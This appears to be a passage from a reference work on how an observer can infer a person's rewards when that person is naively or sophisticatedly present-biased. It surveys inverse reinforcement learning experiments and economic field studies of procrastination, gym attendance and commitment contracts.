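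Subtracting the last equation from the one above it gives 2β = 1, so β is 0.5. The donut is then worth 6 and the café 10. The observer learns β by finding that an improvement of 2 in the delayed meal has the same effect as a loss of 1 in the immediate one. The observer must be able to measure these changes in the same units as the rewards, which is harder with real people than on a map.

A detour is useful evidence because it leads to the same meal as the short route, so a preference for the meal can't explain it. But a consistent demonstrator who enjoys the longer walk would also take the detour. The observer can distinguish this demonstrator from a sophisticated one by closing Donut North, which removes the temptation. The sophisticated demonstrator then takes the short route, while the one who enjoys the walk still takes the detour.

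### Removing dates that nobody used

An observer who doesn't know the rewards can sometimes tell whether a demonstrator is naive or sophisticated by changing which options are available. *Revealing Naïveté and Sophistication from Procrastination and Preproperation* (Freeman, 2021) studies how to tell the two types apart by when they act. The following tests use O'Donoghue and Rabin's example of a person who must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's movie. The movies are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, in that order.

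| Saturdays available | Consistent | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A consistent demonstrator always writes on the best available date, so removing a date it wasn't going to use doesn't change when it writes, whatever the movies are worth.

With all four Saturdays available, the naive demonstrator writes on the last one. With only the first and last available, it writes on the first. This pair of choices shows that it mispredicted its own behavior, because a sophisticated demonstrator could never make both. A sophisticated demonstrator that waited on the first Saturday and wrote on the last would have foreseen that date and preferred it to writing immediately, so it would also choose the last Saturday if only those two were available.

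When three Saturdays are available, the sophisticated demonstrator writes the report on the first. If the observer removes the third, the demonstrator waits until the second, because it will then be unable to put the report off again. Removing an unused date never makes a naive demonstrator act later, since it only takes away a reason to wait, so this kind of delay shows that the demonstrator has foresight.

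Both tests assume that the demonstrator never chooses by mistake and that the costs, which depend on the movies, are the same in every version of the problem. If either assumption fails, a change in the observed date is much weaker evidence.

### Stated plans and commitments

An observer can also ask the demonstrator what it expects to do. The naive demonstrator that joins the gym would say that it will exercise, but then not do so. Repeated forecasting errors in the same direction suggest naivety, though an unexpected event could explain a single error. Accurate forecasts don't distinguish a sophisticated demonstrator from a consistent one, since both predict their own behaviour correctly.

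Willingness to give something up for a commitment can help to separate naive from sophisticated demonstrators. At Donut North, only the sophisticated demonstrator would give up anything to have the door locked. Abbring and colleagues suggest that a demonstrated willingness to restrict one's future choices may be more promising for identification than exclusion restrictions, though they knew of no one who had formally used it for this purpose in their class of models. How far an observer can trust real commitment choices is a separate, empirical question.

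Refusing a commitment is weaker evidence than accepting one, because a sophisticated person may have good reasons to refuse. In Hyndman and Bisin's model, consistent and naive people never set themselves an earlier deadline, but sophisticated people sometimes do. Heidhues and Strack, in *Identifying Procrastination from the Timing of Choices*, prove that when each day's payoff is drawn independently from the same distribution, even a sophisticated person always prefers a later deadline. An extra day gives them another chance at an easy draw. In Hyndman and Bisin's model, by contrast, today's effort is a good predictor of tomorrow's, so waiting a day is less likely to bring an easier task. An observer therefore has to know how effort varies from day to day before treating the refusal of an early deadline as a sign of naivety.

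## Can a learner recover the rewards without knowing the type?

A researcher can check an inferred reward only against the true one, which nobody knows for a real person. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that asking people doesn't solve this, because biases may affect their answers too. Researchers therefore write a program that plans like a biased person, give it a reward, and test whether a learner that sees only its behaviour can recover that reward.

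### Why the learner needs assumptions

Instead of assuming a type, a learner might try to infer the demonstrator's way of planning along with its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine both. They define a *planner* as any rule that turns a reward into behaviour. Someone who walks to Donut North may like donuts and plan well, or hate donuts and plan so badly that they always do the opposite of what would serve them. They may also have a planner that sends them there whatever they like. All of these explanations can fit everything the person ever does, so watching them on more maps doesn't help. Favouring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives a pair that takes about as long to describe as the original, and Armstrong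 and Mindermann argue that a planner that ignores rewards has a shorter description than a realistic account of human biases. The observer therefore has to make what they call a *normative assumption* about what reasonable planning or plausible rewards look like.

One such assumption is that the planner is consistent, naive or sophisticated. This rules out the last two explanations, because none of these types works against its own reward or ignores it. But if the reward is unrestricted, the observer can still find one that explains the behavior under each type, as in the gym example, so the observer has to restrict the reward as well.

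The short list can also mislead an observer if the demonstrator's real bias isn't on it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) return to their student who underestimates how long a paper will take and stays up late to finish it. An observer who explains this as hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

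### Learning the bias from thousands of grids

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn the planner instead. Their demonstrators moved around randomly generated 14 by 14 grids and could slip sideways on any move. Seven squares in each grid had a positive or negative reward, and walls took up at most half of the grid. Two of the demonstrators, one naive and one sophisticated, used hyperbolic discounting and were modelled on the work of Evans and colleagues. The other four were an optimal planner, one that looked only a few steps ahead, and two that misjudged the risk of slipping. Each of the six also had a version with softmax noise.

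The learner was a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of a planning algorithm. It takes a map and a reward and predicts what the demonstrator will do in every square. When the researchers know the reward, they can adjust the network until its predictions match the demonstrator's behaviour. They can then hold the trained network fixed and adjust the reward instead.

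The learner assumes that the demonstrator plans the same way on every grid, but this isn't enough to avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, so Shah and colleagues tried two further assumptions. In the first, the learner knows the true rewards on 7,000 grids, learns the planner from those, and then infers the rewards on another 1,000. In the second, it knows no rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It starts with a planner network that imitates an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together on 8,000 grids.

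For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to imitate either an optimal demonstrator or one with softmax noise, then inferred rewards without adapting the network to the actual demonstrator. They scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred reward and measuring what percentage of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume noisy | Learn planner, some rewards known | Learn planner, assume near-optimal |
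|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Sophisticated with noise | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

With some known rewards, the learner beat both fixed assumptions for all four discounters, and by more than 20 points for the noisy ones. Without known rewards, it did about as well as the better fixed assumption for each discounter, with differences within the margin of error, but nobody had to choose the right assumption in advance. The larger gains depend on thousands of examples with known rewards, which would be very hard to collect from a real person.

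Without noise, present bias made little difference. The method that assumed optimal planning scored 87.3% on an optimal demonstrator and about the same on the naive and sophisticated ones. Shah and colleagues suggest that the learner only has to find the best square, because a planner can then go there and stay. Random grids also probably rarely put a small reward right beside the route to a large one, as the café map deliberately does. A high average score on random grids is therefore weak evidence that a learner can recover the rewards when the demonstrator is tempted.

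The network's own planning errors also lowered its score. An exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour scored 96.1% on the naive demonstrator and 96.7% on the sophisticated one, better than the network that had learned their biases from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that these errors outweigh the benefit of learning the bias. Their conclusion doesn't hold for the noisy discounters, on which the exact planner scored only about 48%.

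Another of their tests shows the impossibility result in practice. When the network learned the planner and the rewards together without first imitating an optimal planner, acting on the rewards it learned earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet on grids with the same rewards but different walls, this version predicted the naive and sophisticated demonstrators' actions better than any other. It predicted about 71% of them correctly, compared with about 62% for the version that started from an optimal planner.

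### Can a known bias make rewards easier to infer?

Chan and colleagues removed the network's errors by giving the observer an exact model of the demonstrator's bias. They simulated eight kinds of bias, including optimism, short-sightedness and softmax noise, by changing one part of the equation that an optimal planner uses. The observer then computed an exact posterior over a limited set of possible rewards. The first test used 64 possible rewards and random environments with ten states.

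Given enough data, seven of the eight biases led to better inferences than rational behaviour did, at one or more levels of the bias. The exception was a bias that distorts the size of gains and losses. The researchers had expected a rational demonstrator to be the easiest to learn from.

A rational demonstrator may act the same way under many different rewards, in which case a learner can't tell from its behaviour which rewards it has. In one 5-by-5 grid, the rational demonstrator always detours around a hole to reach the larger of two rewards. A demonstrator that plans only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward unless that reward is zero, so a learner can find out whether the smaller reward is zero only by watching the short-sighted demonstrator.

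In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, the observer learned almost nothing from a driver who planned seven steps ahead. Its average score was equivalent to giving the true reward a probability of 0.25, the same as guessing. For a driver who planned three steps ahead, the equivalent probability was 0.50.

Present bias has a similar effect on the beta-delta café map, although Chan and colleagues did not study this case. With the same numbers and prior as before and no noise, a consistent demonstrator's route shows only whether the café's value x is above 6, but a naive or sophisticated demonstrator's route shows which of three ranges contains x. The next table gives the information in bits. One bit is what an observer learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

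| What the observer knows about the type | Average information about x from one route |
|---|---|
| It is consistent | 0.88 bits |
| It is naive | 1.57 bits |
| It is sophisticated | 1.52 bits |
| The three types are equally likely | 1.15 bits |

An observer who doesn't know the type learns less than one who knows that the demonstrator is naive or sophisticated, but more than one who knows that it is consistent. This is partly because the walk to Donut North and the detour each also reveal the type. The calculation assumes that the observer already knows β and the value of a donut. Skalse and Abate prove that without such knowledge, the reward can remain ambiguous even with unlimited data.

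One of the eight biases that Chan and colleagues tested was hyperbolic discounting, but their hyperbolic demonstrator was neither naive nor sophisticated. It calculates the value V of a state from the current reward r and the value V′ of the next state:

V = (r + V′)/(1 + kV′)

Suppose the only reward ahead is R, and it is d steps away. Applying the rule d times gives V = R/(1 + kRd), which means that

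1/V = 1/R + kd

Each extra period of delay adds k to 1/V, whatever the size of the reward. If one reward is worth more than another from far away, it is still worth more close up, so this demonstrator never shows the preference reversal that separates naive from sophisticated planning.

### What does a wrong model cost?

An observer needs a good model of the bias to benefit from a biased demonstrator. In Chan and colleagues' tests, an observer that wrongly assumed softmax noise could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. The observer in the corridor that assumed no discounting had the same problem.

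A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, an observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed noise. So did an observer that confused looking only a few steps ahead with having a low discount factor, which are both forms of short-sightedness.

This is encouraging if the observer knows the demonstrator's type but has β slightly wrong. It is less so if the observer confuses naive with sophisticated, because the two types can behave very differently with the same reward and β, as in the five-day task. Neither Chan and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues tested a naive model on a sophisticated demonstrator, or the reverse.

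### A test with a standard algorithm

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior*, Zatezalo (2023) tried to recover rewards from both types with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard algorithm. It looks for a reward that would lead a noisy planner to visit each square about as often as the demonstrator does. It does not account for changing preferences.

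The demonstrators moved around a 6-by-6 grid with a small, a medium and a large reward, and chose a random action 20% of the time. The naive and sophisticated demonstrators discounted rewards by the hyperbola 1/(1 + kd). Zatezalo recovered rewards from each type, generated paths from those rewards, and compared the paths with ones generated in the same way for an unbiased demonstrator.

The similarity was highest when k = 0.02, at 42.6% for the sophisticated type and 39% for the naive type. With steeper discounting, it fell to 30.6% for the sophisticated type (k = 0.2) and 24.7% for the naive type (k = 0.1). Zatezalo concludes that the algorithm learns rewards better from sophisticated demonstrators than from naive ones.

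The evidence for this is weak. At k = 0.02, a reward ten steps away keeps 83% of its value, so these demonstrators are barely biased. Yet the similarity is only about 40%, so much of the mismatch probably comes from something else, such as the random actions. The measure is also loose, because it treats two points as close even if they are more than two squares apart.

The demonstrators may not be faithful versions of the naive and sophisticated types. Zatezalo says there wasn't time to fully adapt the earlier recursion. That recursion increases the delay by one with each imagined step, whereas the formula in the thesis chooses the delay that gives the highest value.

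### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A search of arXiv papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test of how well a learner recovers rewards from naive or sophisticated demonstrators. The search did not cover work published only elsewhere. The closest match was the draft by Abbring and colleagues, whose simulations include only sophisticated people and are meant to estimate β and δ.

Other recent work models different limitations. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) is about biases in what people pay attention to. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences together with discounting, limited planning and occasional random choices.

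*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also limits the planner to a short list, in this case of planning depths. Its model combines four planners that share one reward but differ in how many future steps they sum it over. A separate network estimates which depths a person is using in each state.

The model was tested on 52 people in a pedestrian-crossing simulation and 47 in a driving simulation. Its top prediction matched 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions in episodes it had not trained on, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. For the drivers, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%.

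These percentages measure how well the model predicts actions, which doesn't guarantee that its rewards are accurate. Shah and colleagues' best predictor had learned almost useless rewards. Kim and colleagues also found that measures based on the inferred planning depth correlated with self-reported anxiety and impulsivity. This is some independent evidence that the model captures how people plan, but it doesn't test whether the inferred reward is right.

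## How common are naive and sophisticated people?

These tests used demonstrators programmed to be naive or sophisticated. An observer of a real person needs a prior over the types, and economists have gathered some evidence that can inform it.

Three quantities tell the types apart: how people want to behave in the future, how they expect to behave, and what they then do. For a consistent person, all three agree. For a sophisticated person only the last two agree, and for a naive person only the first two. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, set out this scheme and add that all three quantities differ for a partially naive person. They measure self-awareness with a ratio taken from earlier work by Augenblick and Rabin:

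awareness = (1 − expected β)/(1 − β)

The ratio is 0 for a naive person and 1 for a sophisticated one.

### Forecasts of unpleasant work

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 participants for seven weeks. The participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on a later date. They also predicted what they would choose once the work was immediate.

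In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gives an estimated β of 0.83. Based on their predictions, they understood an estimated share of no more than 24% of their present bias, so they expected a β of at least 0.96. Another abstract of the paper puts this share at 9–18%, based on estimates for individuals.

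Augenblick and Rabin also found *projection bias*, the tendency to assume that present feelings will last. Participants wanted 4–12% fewer tasks when they decided just after working instead of just before. Someone who volunteers while rested and backs out while tired may be making this mistake, even with a β of 1.

### Forecasts of gym visits

Carrera and colleagues studied 1,248 members of a fitness centre in the American Midwest. On average, members expected to make 11.5 visits over the next four weeks and made 7.2. With a payment of $7 per visit, they expected 17.7 and made 13.3. In both cases, they overestimated their attendance by more than four visits.

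To find out whether members were also partly aware of the problem, Carrera and colleagues asked how much they would pay for an incentive. A person who expects to make 8 visits, and is content with that, should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. A higher valuation suggests that the person wants the incentive to change their behaviour. When offered $1 per visit, members expected 12.92 visits but valued the offer at $18.30. Some of the excess could come from a general readiness to accept offers, so the researchers repeated the calculation without the first dollar. Members still valued the change in their behaviour at $1.20 for each further dollar of incentive.

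The resulting estimates are 0.55 for β and 0.84 for the expected β, which puts awareness at about 36%. The estimates rely on the assumption that the day-to-day variation in the effort of going to the gym follows an exponential distribution. Heidhues and Strack showed that such assumptions can strongly affect an estimate of β, although the researchers here had forecasts and randomly assigned payments as well as attendance records.

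Awareness was easy to change. Some members saw a graph of their past visits, estimated their weekly average and learned that earlier participants had overestimated their own attendance by one visit a week. This lowered the expected β from 0.86 to 0.78 and raised awareness from 30% to 49%. A person's degree of naivety might therefore change from one month to the next.

### Students who set their own deadlines

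Bisin and Hyndman, who developed the drifting-effort model, also ran a field experiment, reported in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (2019). Students at New York University had to put lists of 150 or 200 words into alphabetical order, in their own time and without mistakes. 81 students had a week to do one list for $20, and another 197 had two weeks to do three lists for $15 each. Some students had only the final deadline, some could set themselves earlier ones, and a third group, all with three lists, had evenly spaced deadlines imposed on them.

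Many students with three lists chose binding deadlines, and those who did described themselves as less conscientious. But deadlines did not increase the number of lists students completed. An earlier version, *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2014), reports that students who could set their own deadlines had the lowest completion rate.

The 2014 version also classifies about 42% of the students as present-biased. This figure depends on treating demand for deadlines as a sign of present bias. Bisin and Hyndman found which self-reported traits predicted that a student would set a deadline, then used those traits to classify all the students. The 42% is therefore not independent evidence that commitment reveals present bias.

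Among students with a single list, those classified as present-biased finished later than the others, though about as many of them finished. Their estimated β was below 0.5 at first, and about 0.7 once the model allowed for failed attempts and overconfidence. Among students with three lists, the two groups finished at about the same times, and the estimated present bias was zero. Bisin and Hyndman suggest that repeated tasks prompt people to plan and control themselves.

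Present bias appeared in the one-list groups, where few students wanted deadlines, but not in the three-list groups, where many did. The 2014 version reports little evidence of naive students. The 2019 version instead proposes that students underestimated their self-control when they set the deadlines, which in beta-delta terms means expecting a β below the true one. It also proposes that they overestimated their ability to finish a list and to keep going after a failed attempt. Of the students who completed nothing, 69.8% had submitted at least one list with a mistake.

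### Does choosing a commitment show sophistication?

Researchers usually take choosing a commitment as a sign of sophistication, because only someone who foresees giving in should accept a restriction on their later choices. Carrera and colleagues tested this interpretation by offering gym members some commitments that made little sense.

Gym members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they made at least 8, 12 or 16 visits in four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so the only reason to choose it is the pressure it creates to go to the gym. Yet 64% chose it at 8 visits, 49% at 12 and 32% at 16. Members also chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they made fewer than 8, 12 or 16 visits. Between 27% and 34% accepted these contracts to exercise less.

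Nearly half of the members who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted the contract for fewer visits at the same threshold. Some people may have a reason to exercise less, but nobody can want to commit both to at least 12 visits and to at most 11. Members who accepted one kind of contract were also more likely to accept the other. Carrera and colleagues attribute this to errors in judging what a contract is worth, or to a feeling that one ought to say yes.

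Random errors inflate demand for anything that few people want. In one example from the literature, 5% of people want a contract and everyone chooses wrongly 10% of the time, so 14% choose it. By the same arithmetic, only about a third of those who choose it want it.

There is also a reason for sophisticated people to refuse. Suppose the effort of a gym visit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and its later benefit is 8. A person who expects a β of 0.8 predicts that they will go whenever the effort is below 6.4. A contract that forced them to go every day would add the visits with an effort between 6.4 and 8, which are worth making. These come up on 16% of days and gain 0.8 on average. But it would also force them to go when the effort is above 8, which happens on 20% of days and loses 1 on average. They are better off without the contract. (The numbers are invented, but the case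 follows one that Carrera and colleagues analyse.)

If most contracts are unattractive for this reason, greater awareness should make people less willing to sign, because they expect to fail more often. As predicted, the information about past visits reduced acceptance of the contracts for more visits by 8 percentage points and increased what members would pay for an incentive to change their behaviour.

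Carrera and colleagues argue that members did not misread "fewer" as "more", because those who expected to go often thought they were likely to meet a contract for more visits and unlikely to meet one for fewer. Inattention does not explain the result either, since excluding people who failed the attention and comprehension checks changed almost nothing.

Errors may not explain every acceptance. Just over half of the members who accepted a contract for more visits turned down the matching contract for fewer, so they might have wanted the commitment. But even this group did not show a stronger desire to change their behaviour on the separate measure. When the researchers assigned the 12-visit contract at random, it also had a similar effect on members who had wanted it (3.5 extra visits) and those who had not (4.0).

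Other studies may give commitment more weight as evidence. Carrera and colleagues list three that found more demand for commitment among people who seemed more impatient, and two that found less. Price may matter too. In one experiment, demand for restrictions fell sharply when they cost even a little, but demand for commitment did not fall sharply in Schilbach's study of incentives to stay sober. A person who gives something up for a commitment whatever happens later, as the demonstrator does by taking the detour to the café, is harder to dismiss as someone who just said yes.

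People who really want commitment are not necessarily fully sophisticated. *When Commitment Fails* describes an experiment in which low-income people could open a savings account and choose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. The accounts increased savings considerably on average, but 55% of clients broke their plan and lost money. One explanation is that they set the penalty too low to overcome their self-control problem. These clients look partially naive, because a fully naive client would have seen no need for a penalty, and a fully sophisticated one would have set it high enough or not opened an account.

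Ericson and Laibson call it an open question why pure commitments are so rare in markets and why people will usually pay so little for them. They also point out that a desire for commitment and inconsistent preferences don't always go together, since some of the theories they review include one without the other.

### Consistent people who finish late

An observer may be able to explain late work without assuming that the person is present-biased, whether naive or sophisticated. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, distinguish three kinds of procrastination: carrying out a planned delay that leaves too little time, putting off something one had intended to do earlier, and never settling on a time at all.

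They compared simulations of each kind with records of 173 psychology students, who had to take part in seven hours of research studies during a 16-week semester. The records fell into eight clusters. Some students finished early, some worked steadily, and others left nearly everything to the end.

An exponential discounter can produce this last pattern. If the credit for the work seems to arrive only at the end of the semester, and the weekly discount factor is 0.9, the best plan is to enjoy the free time first and work later, so the student finishes late as planned. Without discounting, a student in the same model works as early as possible, or spreads the work out if long weeks are especially tiring.

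When the reward comes as soon as the seven hours are complete, ordinary discounting no longer explains the delay. Chebolu and Dayan use a model that discounts future effort more steeply than future reward, with a weekly factor of 0.5 for effort and 0.9 for reward. In an invented example, a task takes an effort of 1 and gives a reward of 3 on completion. Doing it now is worth 3 − 1 = 2, but doing it next week seems to be worth 2.7 − 0.5 = 2.2, and next week the comparison will be the same. In Chebolu and Dayan's simulation, the student first plans to start in two weeks, then postpones the start by another two, and so on until the deadline. This student is naive in the sense used here, although the discounting is not beta-delta.

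In a third model, the student waits for a study that looks interesting. Some of the real students said they had done this. Others said the consequences had seemed too distant to motivate them, or that they had known the work would be quick.

Chebolu and Dayan compared the shapes of the curves by eye. They did not estimate how many students each model describes or simulate a sophisticated student. Their results show that several mechanisms could be at work, so a late finish alone shouldn't make an observer much more confident that a student is naive.

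### Patient people who forecast badly

Preference reversals are usually better evidence of present bias than lateness is. But Gabaix and Laibson (2017) show in *Myopia and Discounting* how someone who cares about the future as much as the present could still reverse their preferences.

Their agent doesn't know how good a future reward will be. It imagines the reward and gets an estimate that is right on average but noisy, and the noise grows with the delay. Since the estimate is unreliable, a good Bayesian moves it towards the average for rewards of that kind. If this average is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, the agent's average forecast is the true value multiplied by

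1/(1 + at)

where a is the variance of the noise for one period divided by the variance of the rewards themselves. This is the hyperbola that Evans and colleagues used, with a in place of k, so the agent tends to reverse its preference between 100 and 110 just as in their example.

According to Gabaix and Laibson, this agent acts like a naive hyperbolic discounter. It does not want commitment, because its later choices will rest on better information. An observer who considers only the three types would probably classify it as naive, infer the right long-run reward, and offer the wrong help. A clear description of the meal might help someone who can't picture how good the café will be, but locking the door of Donut North would not.

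The two accounts make different predictions about experience. If reversals come from bad forecasts, as in Gabaix and Laibson's account, they should become rarer as people get to know a kind of choice and forecast it better. They should also be rarer when people have more time to think, and more common when people are distracted. An observer could therefore check whether someone still gives in after walking past the same donut shop a hundred times. Taking a longer route to avoid the shop would also count against Gabaix and Laibson's account, though they present it as operating alongside present bias, not replacing it.

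### Choosing a prior

Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2020), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, come closest to measuring each type's share directly. Using data from a programme that provided insecticide-treated bed nets in rural Odisha, India, they estimate that about two-thirds of their sample were time-inconsistent, and that both the naive and the sophisticated were considerably present-biased. In the 2025 version, they still write that little is known about the distribution of such people.

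McGranaghan, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026) registered a study, *Forward and Backward Naivete in Unpleasant Tasks*, that extends Augenblick and Rabin's design to at least 125 people. It will test whether people recognize present bias in their past choices as well as their future ones, and is due to run until June 2027.

For now, an observer could assume that between 42% (the New York students) and 67% (Odisha) of people are present-biased. If these people all have the same β and are each either fully naive or fully sophisticated, their average awareness equals the proportion of them who are sophisticated, which is between 9% and 36% based on the estimates above. These figures come from a mix of students, gym members and Indian households, so the ranges are rough at best.

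The next table applies such priors to the earlier five-day task, which the demonstrator never completes. As before, the benefit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, δ = 1 and there is no noise. The calculation is original to this reference and uses the two published estimates of β.

| Prior: consistent / naive / sophisticated | Chance the task was worth doing, β = 0.55 | Chance the task was worth doing, β = 0.83 |
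|---|---|---|
| 0.58 / 0.27 / 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| 0.33 / 0.61 / 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.12 |

The choice of prior over types changes the answer much less than the choice of β. At β = 0.83, a present-biased demonstrator would rather do this task now than tomorrow, so neither type procrastinates. The evidence doesn't support a single β, because the estimates come from different activities and because the New York students seemed to have a strong bias with one list and no bias with three.

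The evidence supports giving naivety more weight than sophistication when people face unpleasant tasks, but not treating the two as the only forms of present bias. An average awareness of 36% could mean that about a third of people are sophisticated and the rest are naive, or that everyone is partially naive. Partially naive people would behave differently from either group. On the beta-delta café map, a partially naive demonstrator with the gym members' average values (a β of 0.55 and an expected β of 0.84) goes straight to Donut South if the café is worth between 6 and 7.1. Between 7.1 and 10.9, it sets out for the café and ends up at Donut North. It never takes the detour, whereas a fully sophisticated demonstrator with the same β would take it for any café value between 8 and 10.9.
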